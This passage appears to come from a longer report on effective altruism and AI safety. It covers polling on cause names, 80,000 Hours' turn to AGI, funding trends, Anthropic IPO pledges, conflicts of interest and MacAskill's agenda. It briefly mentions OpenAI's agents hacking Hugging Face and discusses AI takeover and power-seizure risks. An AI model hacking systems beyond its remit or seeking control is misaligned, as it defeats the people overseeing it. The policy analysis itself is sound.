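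The third study compared whole movements with particular causes. About 1,200 British adults, weighted to match the population, saw the names with descriptions. AI safety scored 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Pandemic preparedness was level with the top two, while effective altruism and climate action scored about the same as effective giving. Rethink Priorities estimates that 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, but only 61% would rate it above effective giving.

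The British public liked AI safety slightly more than effective altruism and much more than longtermism. They did not consistently prefer specific causes to broad ideas. Global catastrophic risk reduction, a broad idea, was as popular as AI safety, and climate change, a specific cause, was no more popular than effective altruism. David Moss of Rethink Priorities pointed this out when an automatic summary of the results got it wrong.

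Before revealing the results, Rethink Priorities also opened betting markets on six of them at Manifold, a prediction site. The bettors got four of the six wrong. For example, they gave effective giving a 72% chance of beating AI safety, and they expected effective altruism to beat global catastrophic risk reduction. People are evidently not very good at guessing what the public will find off-putting.

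#### Why liking is different from joining

None of the studies asked participants to join anything. Participants in the British study did choose the subject they would most like to learn more about, and their answers differed from the ratings. AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction still came out on top, but pandemic preparedness did poorly, perhaps because people felt they had heard enough about pandemics. If people can like a cause without wanting to read about it, liking it is even weaker evidence that they would change careers for it.

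An average rating is of little use to a movement that needs only a few thousand committed workers. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 people who hear one name go on to join, and 1 in 200 who hear another. The second name brings in five times as many recruits, even if most of the public finds it irritating. The studies also had each person rate several items side by side, whereas a student at a club fair may see only one poster. Rethink Priorities suggests showing different people different advertisements and counting who signs up to a mailing list. Those counts would guide a student organiser much better than a difference of a third of a point on a rating scale.

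The ratings matter more for politics. A law to regulate AI needs voters' approval, even if those voters would never attend a reading group. It is therefore useful to know that "AI safety" is popular and that adding longtermism to the case would probably make it less popular.

### How many people have heard of effective altruism

Most Americans have no opinion of effective altruism, so its public reputation gives AI safety groups little reason to keep their distance. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports a survey of about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. In it, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The researchers asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words and concluded that only 1 to 2% knew what it was, or about 1% on a stricter test. Some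 62% had heard of OpenAI, and about 1% had heard of 80,000 Hours.

Among those who knew about effective altruism, 65 to 70% felt positive and 20 to 28% negative. These figures are rough, because 1% of 5,600 is only 56 people. People who had also heard of FTX gave the movement lower ratings, averaging 4.4 against 5.6 on the stricter test. The scandal may have lowered their opinion, but some may have first heard of effective altruism because of it. The share of people who had heard of FTX fell from 19% in the previous year's survey to 16%.

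The researchers then described the movement in a few sentences to people who had not heard of it, mentioning poverty, factory farming and the risks of AI. Responses were 57% positive, 36% neutral and 7% negative, slightly less favourable than in 2024. So the focus on AI does not put off most people when they meet it as one item in a list, though that is much milder than a retreat where everyone talks about AI.

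Awareness of effective altruism is higher where AI safety groups recruit. People who had attended certain highly ranked universities were more likely to know about it than other graduates, and men were two to three times as likely to know about it as women. The organisers who fear for their reputation may therefore be right to worry on their own campuses, even though most people in the surrounding town would not recognise the name. Women who had not heard of the movement liked the description more than average, which suggests that its shortage of women has more to do with whom it reaches and how it treats them than with its basic idea.

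### What the movement's leaders wanted in 2024

Many of the movement's leaders favoured some separation between effective altruism and AI safety. In 2024 Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run organisations that build and support the movement. They strongly agreed that AI safety should include many more people who are not into effective altruism, as global health and animal welfare already do. They also agreed that the top 20 universities should have separate groups for effective altruism and AI safety, and that most AI outreach should neither present effective altruism's ideas nor assume its way of thinking.

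This was not because they had lost interest in AI. On average they wanted 26.8% of the movement's resources to go to AI over the next five years, 15.7% to global health, 14.7% to farmed animals, 10.2% to building effective altruism and related communities, and 8.2% to biosecurity. In a broader split, they gave 45.2% to longtermist causes and 46.4% to near-term work on people and animals combined. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%.

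The leaders' share for AI was close to the 23% that members had chosen the winter before. The difference was larger for global health and development, to which members had given 30% and leaders gave less. The leaders did not want to put everything into AI, but there is some evidence that they care less about poverty than the members do.

Leaders were split on whether to promote AI safety more than the movement's other ideas, and leaned slightly against it. Support for doing so had fallen by more than one point on a seven-point scale since the 2023 meeting, but the guests had also changed. Organisers chose many of the 2024 guests because they worked on the movement's branding and funding, and such people may be especially aware of the drawbacks of looking like a movement about AI. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed. The survey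 is a useful record of what 25 influential people thought that day, but it is weak evidence of what anyone else thought.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

80,000 Hours decided in March 2025 to put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. It also thought it had too few people to cover AI properly and keep researching everything else. The decision mattered to the whole movement because more members credited 80,000 Hours with getting them involved than credited any other source.

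80,000 Hours kept its old material on other causes online, though less prominently, and its job board still listed some jobs outside AI, since adding them took little time away from the new work. It also went ahead with a commercial edition of its general career guide, which was nearly finished. New work on pandemics or nuclear weapons could still qualify, because staff would judge it by how much it helped AI go better, not by how closely it was related to AI. The change was smaller for the advisers, who already gave priority to people interested in AI, than for the podcast, which had covered a wide range of subjects.

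When 80,000 Hours announced this on the EA Forum, a commenter, Rocky, thought the new work would be valuable but was "deeply saddened". Rocky wanted a new organisation for AGI and a slimmed-down 80,000 Hours that still advised people on every cause. Rocky thought smaller projects would find it very hard to replace the search rankings, trust and experience that 80,000 Hours had built over thirteen years. Rocky also argued that the change might be a mistake even if one expected AGI within five years, since the world would need experts on nuclear war and pandemics whether or not those experts expected AGI that soon, and somebody should still be reducing suffering in the time left if a catastrophe was coming.

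A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might yet create one, but still had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site. The staff member said that the site did not convey how urgent they believed AI to be, and that they wanted to be honest about that. They added that 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for years, so the break with the past was smaller than Rocky suggested. In the same discussion, another commenter worried that people who usually discover effective altruism through poverty or animals would find AI too abstract and give up. A staff member agreed that losing such newcomers would be a real loss but thought the change was justified anyway, and said that AI no longer felt abstract to many people.

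The argument about honesty is strong, because an adviser who thinks one problem is far more pressing than the rest, and hides this to attract a wider audience, would be doing what critics accused the movement's founders of. But Rocky's proposal would also have allowed honesty, since an organisation devoted to AGI could have stated its views openly under its own name. The case for using the existing site depends on speed, because a new one would have needed years to find an audience.

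It is also unclear how much one more route into AI safety was worth. By March 2025 a student interested in AI could already turn to BlueDot, MATS or dozens of clubs. A student interested in animals or global health had fewer places to ask for career advice, and 80,000 Hours named only two, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. It saw room for an equivalent for biosecurity and nuclear security. The movement's own test of neglectedness favours the broader advice. 80,000 Hours could answer that the scale of AI risk outweighs this, and that the field was still short of good people. Whether that is right depends on how soon AGI arrives, which the organisation's readers disagreed about.

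### The principles-first policy

By contrast, CEA's chief executive, Zach Robinson, had committed the organization to a principles-first approach, which means promoting effective altruism's way of thinking rather than any single cause. Under this policy, CEA should teach newcomers how to compare malaria, factory farming and AI, and let them choose.

The two policies are compatible. 80,000 Hours still accepts the principles and believes it has an answer to what matters most, while CEA thinks somebody should keep asking the question. 80,000 Hours mentioned CEA as one of the organisations that would continue to build the wider community. But CEA mainly runs events and supports groups, so it does not replace the career advice that 80,000 Hours stopped developing.

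A principles-first policy also does not guarantee a balanced conference. Even if CEA invites speakers from every cause, students will notice if most of the well-paid jobs at the careers fair are in AI. Newcomers would find the policy easier to trust if CEA published how much stage time, money and staff time each cause received.

### What each side gains and loses

AI safety gains people by having its own ways in. A computing student can learn about the subject without first deciding what to think about Peter Singer, longtermism or Sam Bankman-Fried, and a club only about AI can more easily work with people in AI ethics. The field is also harder to dismiss as the hobby of one social circle.

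AI safety may lose some of the habits that effective altruists try to teach, such as asking whether a job does more good than harm. 80,000 Hours thinks these habits matter most in places where a well-meaning person can do great damage by accident, such as AI companies. Advice to club organisers in 2022 included a similar warning that excitement about powerful AI could lead students to build it. Somebody who joined for the technical puzzles may see little difference between making a model safer and making it more capable. Effective altruism is an imperfect safeguard, since its own funder once gave $30 million to OpenAI. At the 2024 forum, many leaders neither agreed nor disagreed that the movement's principles should become a core part of the AI safety field.

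A separate AI club could make life easier for effective altruism members with other interests. At Columbia, Banerjee had spent his time on the two students who chose AI safety and neglected the other three. With two clubs, organisers would no longer have to choose between such groups, and a student who joined out of concern about malaria would be less likely to feel like a second-class member.

The movement would also lose some of its most energetic recruits. On a campus with only four or five students willing to organise anything, splitting them between two clubs may leave both weak. If everyone who cares about AI leaves, the effective altruism club can no longer compare causes properly, because none of the remaining members will make the best case for AI safety.

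Newcomers who would have chosen another cause may have the most to lose. A biology student who hears about AI safety first, from a club with no reason to mention alternatives, may never learn that pandemic prevention needs people with their training, something a good effective altruism group would have told them.

Nobody has compared similar universities with joint and separate EA and AI safety groups to see how many students each arrangement brings in, or where those students end up. The organisers who voted for distance from EA in 2024 were already running AI safety clubs. The EA Survey will not settle the question either, because someone who goes from a BlueDot course to an AI safety job has no particular reason to fill it in.

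## Where the money goes, 2012 to 2026

In 2025 about half of the effective altruism movement's spending still went to global health, and about 30% went to all global catastrophic risks combined, including AI. People who say that AI has taken over the movement usually go by what they hear at conferences, in student groups and from career advisers, rather than by its spending. But spending on AI safety has risen steeply since 2025, and the founders of one AI company have pledged far more than the movement has ever spent.

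### Spending by cause

For several years the most familiar figures came from *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of public records that one member of the movement published in 2022. It listed $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. The tally excluded roughly a fifth of Open Philanthropy's grants, such as those for criminal justice reform, because they fell outside the movement's usual causes. It also included several years before Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant in 2015, so the high average for health is weak evidence of which way spending was moving by the end of the period.

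AI grants were hard to count. One reader found only $1.8 million for AI in Open Philanthropy's records for 2022. The compiler replied that some AI grants were also labelled "longtermism", and that the downloaded file showed only one label per grant. This had left one grant of more than $13 million out of the AI total.

A newer estimate for Giving What We Can, in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), covers more than 70 organisations that raise money or choose where it goes. Together they moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024, and the share for catastrophic risks rose from about 20% to 30%. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell handled roughly 80% of the money, so their choices largely determine the totals.

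| Cause, 2025 | All organisations | Coefficient Giving | All except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| Global catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Climate change and other | 10% | 5% | 30% |

In the winter of 2023 to 2024, members wanted 30% of spending to go to global health and 39% to AI and other existential risks. Spending in 2025 favoured global health more than members did. Animals got only about half of the 19% that members wanted for them, so animal advocates had more reason to feel neglected than supporters of global health did.

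The percentages are rough, partly because Moore sorted the money into causes with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A few funders also did not share their figures, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so the share for catastrophic risks may be a little low. That category includes risks other than AI, and Moore gives no separate figure for AI.

### Commitments, grants and money moved

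Figures for the same organisation can differ because they measure different things. "Money moved" counts donations when the donor hands them over. A grant is an award to a particular recipient, and a commitment is a promise that may take years to pay out. Moore credits GiveWell with moving about $490 million in 2025, excluding money from Coefficient Giving. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell reports committing $418 million in grants in 2025. The figures can both be right, since GiveWell doesn't have to grant money in the year it arrives.

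The same caution applies to the largest figure for AI, the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025. AI safety organisations will not spend the full $1 billion in 2026, because some of the grants cover more than one year. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is getting $68 million over three.

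Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI in 2025, about 18% of Moore's $2 billion figure. That is a reasonable first guess at AI's share of the movement's spending that year, but it divides commitments by money moved and leaves out every other funder of AI safety.

### Does AI crowd out other causes?

Moore's figures suggest that global health received more money in 2025 than in 2024, even though its share of the total fell. In 2024, catastrophic risks received about 20% of $1.2 billion, or $240 million. Global health received less than the remaining $960 million, because some of that certainly went to animals and climate change. In 2025, health received about $1 billion, while spending on catastrophic risks grew faster, to about $600 million.

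In November 2025, by contrast, a member who updated the 2022 tally first concluded that total funding had been falling since 2022 and that AI and other longtermist work was now squeezing global health. But the figures for 2025 were guesses. GiveWell's records looked complete only to the end of June, so the member doubled them to get about $195 million for the year. Commenters pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant about $350 million, and that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. The member added better data and withdrew some of the conclusions. GiveWell now appeared to be holding steady while total funding grew, which would hardly be a squeeze. GiveWell went on to commit more than twice the member's first estimate.

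After FTX collapsed, funding for animals seems to have fallen most. One reader calculated from the same data that grants fell by 9% for global health, 13% for longtermist causes and 23% for animals between 2022 and 2024. Some of the drop for animals may only reflect timing, because Open Philanthropy had made several large grants in 2021 that paid out over two or three years.

Funding for both AI and health is growing very fast in 2026. Coefficient Giving promised GiveWell's recommended programmes $300 million over the three years from 2023, according to its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). It then set aside $175 million for 2026 and raised that to $1 billion in July.

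| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving: biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| Coefficient Giving: GiveWell's recommendations | About $100 million | About $100 million | $1 billion |
| GiveWell: all grants | $397 million | $418 million | About $1 billion expected |

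The last two rows overlap because GiveWell spends money from Coefficient Giving as well as from other donors. GiveWell expects to make only about $1 billion in grants from all its donors in 2026, so it will presumably hold some of the new money until 2027.

The largest single grant also went to health. Coefficient Giving (2026) is paying $212 million of the $276 million cost of the Congolese bed nets, more than it has ever given to one project. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving has also launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries cope with cuts in foreign aid. It says it is significantly increasing its giving to farm animal welfare, but it has not stated a total for 2026.

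#### Why health is getting so much

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a "one-off surge". Coefficient Giving expects other donors to bring a lot of new money to global health in the coming years. If they do, the cheapest ways to save lives will soon have funding, so it makes sense to pay for them now and give charities time to expand. It has therefore relaxed its standard for health grants from $50 per year of healthy life to $100.

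Beliefs about AI are also speeding up spending on health. Coefficient Giving thinks that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that there will be less need for health charities later. A donor who believes this and has a fixed amount to give for malaria should spend it sooner, so taking AI seriously can increase spending on bed nets in the short run.

GiveWell could not have absorbed the increase a few years ago. Its research staff has grown from 38 to 79 in two years, and it has lowered its funding threshold from 8 times the cost-effectiveness of its benchmark to 6 times. It estimates that the lower threshold may allow about $90 million in extra grants this year. Around $50 million of its grants in the first half of 2026 went to urgent gaps left by cuts in foreign aid, which are unrelated to AI.

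The surge is temporary. If Coefficient Giving's support for GiveWell returns to $175 million in 2027 while its AI commitments stay above $1 billion, AI will be far ahead in its budget.

#### What AI spending costs other causes

Funding for both causes has grown, but health might have received even more without AI. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, and any dollar spent on AI safety can't also go to health. At GiveWell's cost per death averted, $1 billion would prevent about 250,000 deaths, or fewer as the best opportunities run out. Someone who thinks AI safety grants achieve nothing is right to regard spending that much on them instead as a terrible loss, however fast GiveWell is growing.

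It is less clear that the AI money would otherwise have gone to malaria. Coefficient Giving says that the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work is staff time. If so, a larger AI budget would depend more on hiring grantmakers than on taking money from health. Dalva, a member writing on the EA Forum, made the opposite complaint, that the $1 billion for GiveWell would do more good in areas such as AI, biosecurity and American democracy. A commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving has far more than $1 billion left to give, so the commitment need not reduce funding for anything else. Both complaints depend on the budget being tight, but in 2026 it is unusually loose. The years from 2022 to 2024 were a better test of crowding out, and longtermist grants fell by more than health grants did in that period.

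Moore's figures show no sign that donors other than Coefficient Giving are abandoning health for AI. The share of their money that went to health rose from about 60% in 2024 to 70% in 2025, while the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 20% to 10%. Much of the change comes from GiveWell's growth, but the share for catastrophic risks also fell when GiveWell is excluded, from 30% to 20%.

Many members still feel that AI dominates the movement, probably in part because of what the money buys. Health grants pay for nets, vaccines and vitamin A in countries where few members live. Many AI grants pay for salaries, fellowships and student clubs, and newcomers meet the people these grants fund. Kairos alone has $50 million for two years to bring people into AI safety. Coefficient Giving's programme for careers and effective giving, which supports groups that encourage donations to any of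 the main causes, had about $10 million a year until 2026 and has about $30 million this year. Since most recruiters are recruiting for AI, a student could easily and wrongly conclude that AI also gets most of the money.

### The money from Anthropic

Most of the new donors Coefficient Giving expects are people who have become rich from AI, and the most important group works at Anthropic. Anthropic's filing to go public, published on 26 October 2026, confirmed that all seven founders have pledged 80% of their personal shares to charity. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the filing does not specify who will receive the money or when.

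Anthropic listed on 19 November. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the initial price of $83 a share. That is about 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes two more pools of Anthropic shares meant for charity. The values below use the closing price on 23 November, $87.64.

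| Source | Approximate value | What could delay or prevent the giving |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Not legally binding; the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | $74 billion | No timetable; details of its governance still to come |
| Shares that employees have pledged, plus the company's matching shares | $70 billion | Most holders may have to wait up to 180 days to sell |

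The share price had already varied by more than $30 in the first three days of trading. Employees can also put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor a tax deduction now and let them choose charities later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so a gift may sit there for years. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

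#### Will it go to the movement's causes?

Anthropic has several links to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another founder, Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group.

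Anthropic's leaders nevertheless keep their distance from the effective altruism label. Daniela Amodei told an interviewer that she does not identify with the term and has the impression that it is a bit outdated. Some members of the movement found this evasive, given how many of the company's ties to it were public. An Anthropic employee who identifies with the movement thought the remark was misleading but understandable from someone facing a journalist. The employee described the company as far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large firm, but much less close than the movement's own organisations.

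Anthropic's founders could still fund the movement's causes, such as bed nets, while avoiding its name. The evidence so far is mixed. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and warned about extreme concentration of wealth. Anthropic has committed $200 million to research and action on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places young workers at non-profits, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. None of these is among the movement's main causes. The company has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, though Canelakes classes this as political spending.

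Charities from every cause hope for a share of the windfall. Singer told Pollard that the money was a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty, and the head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, expected "quite a bit" of new support for animals.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) treats the new money for health as the product of three uncertain numbers, and the same calculation works for AI safety:

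money for a cause = value of the assets × share given soon × share of the gifts that goes to the cause

If the founders' pledged shares keep their value of $118 billion, the founders give away 5% a year, and a tenth of that goes to AI safety, the field gets $590 million a year. That is a little over half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. If the share price halves and the founders give 1% a year, with a tenth still going to AI safety, the field gets $59 million a year. If the price holds, they give 10% a year, and AI safety gets 40% of that, the field gets $4.7 billion a year. These percentages are invented, but none is far-fetched, and the highest result is 80 times the lowest.

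This uncertainty already matters because health charities are hiring in expectation of money that may never come. Coefficient Giving openly acknowledges that risk, and thinks the new funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero. Members who remember FTX have reason to be nervous. Jeff Kaufman pointed out to Transformer that, unlike with FTX, nobody would claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately, even if the price later collapsed. But charities could still have to lay off the people they had hired for the following year.

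### Conflicts of interest

If much of the new money does go to AI safety, people who got rich from an AI company may end up funding the organisations that check whether AI companies are safe. Suppose an evaluator gets half its budget from Anthropic's staff. Even if its researchers are honest and no donor ever complains, the researchers will know that some of them could lose their jobs if they advise Anthropic to stop a project. Donors also choose whom to fund. If they prefer groups that test models and publish technical research to groups that want to halt development, only the first kind will grow, and after some years the experts will mostly agree with the donors.

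Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's safety policy published in February 2026, has acknowledged part of the problem. The policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic, but he noted that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, thought that groups such as PauseAI, which wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, were unlikely to receive much. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

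Coefficient Giving's position is delicate because Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and served as a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz has repeatedly said he worries that Anthropic, and AI in general, is advancing too quickly for society to control. These statements don't sound like an attempt to protect his investment. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna had moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The transfer removes the personal gain, but the non-profit, which they have not named, will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

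Redwood Research's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood depends on grants from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors had invested in one of OpenAI's closest rivals. There is no sign that these ties influenced the investigation, but a company that disliked the findings could easily use them to cast doubt on it.

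#### Replies and safeguards

Donors in every field support work they believe in, and nobody calls a doctor corrupt for giving to a medical charity. This is a fair defense of funding research on how to make AI systems safer. It is less convincing for funding evaluators, because their value depends on being able to reach conclusions that the donors would hate. For the same reason, a drug company should not be the main funder of the institute that tests its drugs, even if the drugs work.

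Defenders can also point out that some of Anthropic's fiercest critics come from the movement, so shared origins have not produced agreement. Governments now pay for some of the checking too, including through the UK AI Security Institute. And the people who understand AI best may be good judges of what to fund. The philosopher Leif Wenar, a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees spending their money on improving their own industry, but added that they would struggle to resist competitive pressure unless something held the whole industry accountable.

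Policies on such donations vary a lot. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says it has usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer checked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from these companies' employees.

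Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to advance its goals, and it can end up owning shares in them. On 22 October 2026, it adopted a rule that any shares from future investments of this kind will go immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation. As a result, neither Coefficient Giving nor any AI safety group it funds will gain from such a company's success. The foundation is a good choice of recipient because a malaria charity has no say in AI regulation.

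But the rule covers only Coefficient Giving's own investments, not the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to another non-profit, or gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff, which could be many times larger. Giving away shares also does not make the founders less powerful. They will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a founder needs to keep only 2% of their original shares to retain a say in how the group votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board, and Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism has served as one of its trustees. That gives someone from the movement a formal check on the company, but it also gives the movement another reason to be careful when criticising Anthropic.

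In March 2026 one member proposed a test of whether the worry is justified. If it is, within five years Anthropic money would supply more than 40% of non-profit funding for AI safety, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest. The member had no figure for the present share. Those groups could also grow more slowly for an innocent reason, because campaigning for a law may take less money than buying computing power to test models.

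## Proposals for AI safety's place in the movement, 2025 and 2026

Once people could enter AI safety without going through effective altruism, some members wondered what the movement was still for. In October 2025 William MacAskill described three possible answers in a post based on a memo for that year's Meta Coordination Forum. Members could let the movement fade, return it to its older causes, or have it take on the full range of problems that AGI will raise. MacAskill favours the third. In 2026 Matt Reardon added a fourth proposal, to rebuild local communities under the effective altruism name and let their members reach their own conclusions.

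### Letting the movement fade

MacAskill encountered this attitude mainly among people working on AI safety, for instance at Constellation, an office in Berkeley that many of them share. The most favourable version of the attitude is that effective altruism helped some people see how much AI would matter about ten years before everyone else. On this view, that head start was valuable, but comparing causes takes time that people who have found the most urgent problem should use to solve it.

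Someone can take this view without giving up the movement's values. In 2022 Claire Zabel had urged recruiters to talk more about existential risk and less about effective altruism. She replied to MacAskill that most of the movement's leading thinkers still work on AI for effective altruist reasons, though they have stopped putting effort into the movement itself. But she agreed with him that the shift away from effective altruism had gone too far.

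The argument depends on nobody needing to compare options again. One commenter pointed out that people in AI safety still have to choose between research programmes, and that many stop comparing once they have picked the field. The commenter's example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Companies' safety teams spend a lot on it despite serious doubts that it will reduce the risk much.

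Nobody has tested how newcomers would react to any of these proposals, so the following predictions about whom each would attract or lose are inferences. If the movement faded, AI safety organizations would probably find it easier to recruit engineers and policy specialists who want a job without having to adopt a moral philosophy. They would lose some of the people who now join the movement through Singer's books and later turn to AI safety. Supporters of global health and animals would keep their charities but lose the place where they meet people from other causes.

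### Going back to health, animals and giving

MacAskill named nobody who holds this view. He had picked it up from conversations and online discussion, so its supporters might describe it differently. A commenter on his post made a good case for something close to it, arguing that even scientists disagree about AI, so members of a movement focused on it have to rely on the brilliance of leaders "whose success we could not assess". In the commenter's view, nobody doubts that some people in poor countries suffer avoidably and that a little money from rich ones would help.

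Another argument is based on neglectedness. Coefficient Giving expects new money for global health and thinks a big question will be whether there are enough concrete plans for using it and leaders able to carry them out. A movement that is good at finding and training such people might do more in global health than in AI safety, which can now recruit without the movement's help.

MacAskill worries that some people use the principles-first policy as cover for keeping the "same old cause-areas we always had". He compares them to environmentalists who kept opposing nuclear power because their movement always had. This is a good objection to choosing malaria out of loyalty, but it does not apply to someone who has compared the causes and thinks AI safety no longer needs the movement's help.

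This proposal would probably attract donors who want measured results, and newcomers who find talk of AI off-putting. It could drive away many of the most involved members, because they give AI a higher priority than others do.

### MacAskill's broader agenda

MacAskill wants the movement to help the whole transition to a world with AGI go well, and keeping AI under human control is only part of that. Even if AI systems do exactly what they are told, a small group could use them to seize power. The systems might also have welfare of their own, or be so persuasive that public debate breaks down. The work he proposes includes protecting democracy, deciding what character AI systems should have, governing space, and addressing "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence bit by bit without a sudden takeover. Work on health, animals, pandemics and AI safety would continue.

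He gave rough targets, with a "maybe" in front of most of them:

| | Proposed share |
|---|---|
| Curriculum | 30% or more on causes other than AI safety, pandemics, animals and global health |
| Online debate | About 50% on making the transition to a world with AGI go well |
| People's main work | About 15% in the newer causes at first, rising to 30% or more |
| People who might move into the newer causes within a few years | 50% or more |

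The share for debate seems to include AI safety, while the shares for curriculum and work leave it out.

His main reason is that so few people work on the newer problems. Programmes such as MATS train AI safety researchers, and some employers offer them about $1 million a year to start, including shares. Almost nothing comparable exists for someone who wants to prevent an AI-assisted coup. He also thinks the timing suits students. A typical member of a university group is 20 and needs about three years before contributing to AI safety. A student who joined in 2025 would start in 2028, which may be too late if AGI comes soon. But many of the newer questions will still matter after AGI arrives.

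MacAskill admits that the newer causes have few organisations to join. For now, most people would pursue other careers and be ready to switch, much as people interested in AI risk did around 2014. He also thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass people within ten years, and plans to reassess his own focus after five years.

#### Does the risk of a takeover come first?

Toby Ord argued that even someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely has reason to plan for what happens if people avoid one. In his example, there is a 90% chance of a takeover and, if people avoid it, a 90% chance that they waste most of the future's value. The chance of a very good future is then 1%. Completely solving either problem raises it to 10%, but halving both risks raises it to about 30%.

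Which approach preserves more value depends on the numbers assumed. In MacAskill's example, the chance of a takeover is 90% and the other problems would destroy half of the remaining value. Eliminating the takeover risk would then preserve 50% of the future's potential value, while halving both that risk and the loss from the other problems would preserve 41%. But halving both is probably easier than eliminating one, so even people who are very worried about a takeover have reason to support some work on the other problems.

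#### Could it make a pause less likely?

Wei Dai, who once worked in cryptography, raised the most serious objection, because it implies that MacAskill's plan could do harm. Dai thinks that at least one of the newer problems will probably stay unsolved unless the world pauses AI development for decades. Understanding AI welfare, for example, may require a theory of consciousness. If a movement forms around these problems, its members' incomes and reputations will depend on seeming to have solutions, so they may resist the conclusion that a pause is needed.

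MacAskill is in favour of slowing down too, but thinks that most of the benefit comes early. By his estimate, stretching a burst of rapid AI progress from six months to a year does at least as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and it is far easier to achieve. Dai answered that several problems may all have to go right, and gave a formula to show what difference this makes. Measured in years, it gives each problem a 50% chance of being solved with no pause, and every ten years of pause halves the chance of failure:

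| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade of a pause helps half as much as the first if there is one problem to solve, but slightly more than the first if there are four. The value of a long pause therefore depends on how many problems people must solve together, and neither Dai nor MacAskill had evidence about that. Another commenter asked why MacAskill's list omitted preparing for a pause, since he supports one once AI reaches human level.

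#### Are effective altruists the right people?

A researcher who already works on several of these topics would not want to double the number of people working on them if all the newcomers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. The researcher feared that the newcomers would frame every problem in terms of individual welfare and miss how cultures and institutions change. MacAskill replied that effective altruism should not be the only hub for this work, but that almost nobody else was doing it. Another commenter disagreed, saying that AI ethicists had been working on AI and democracy for some time.

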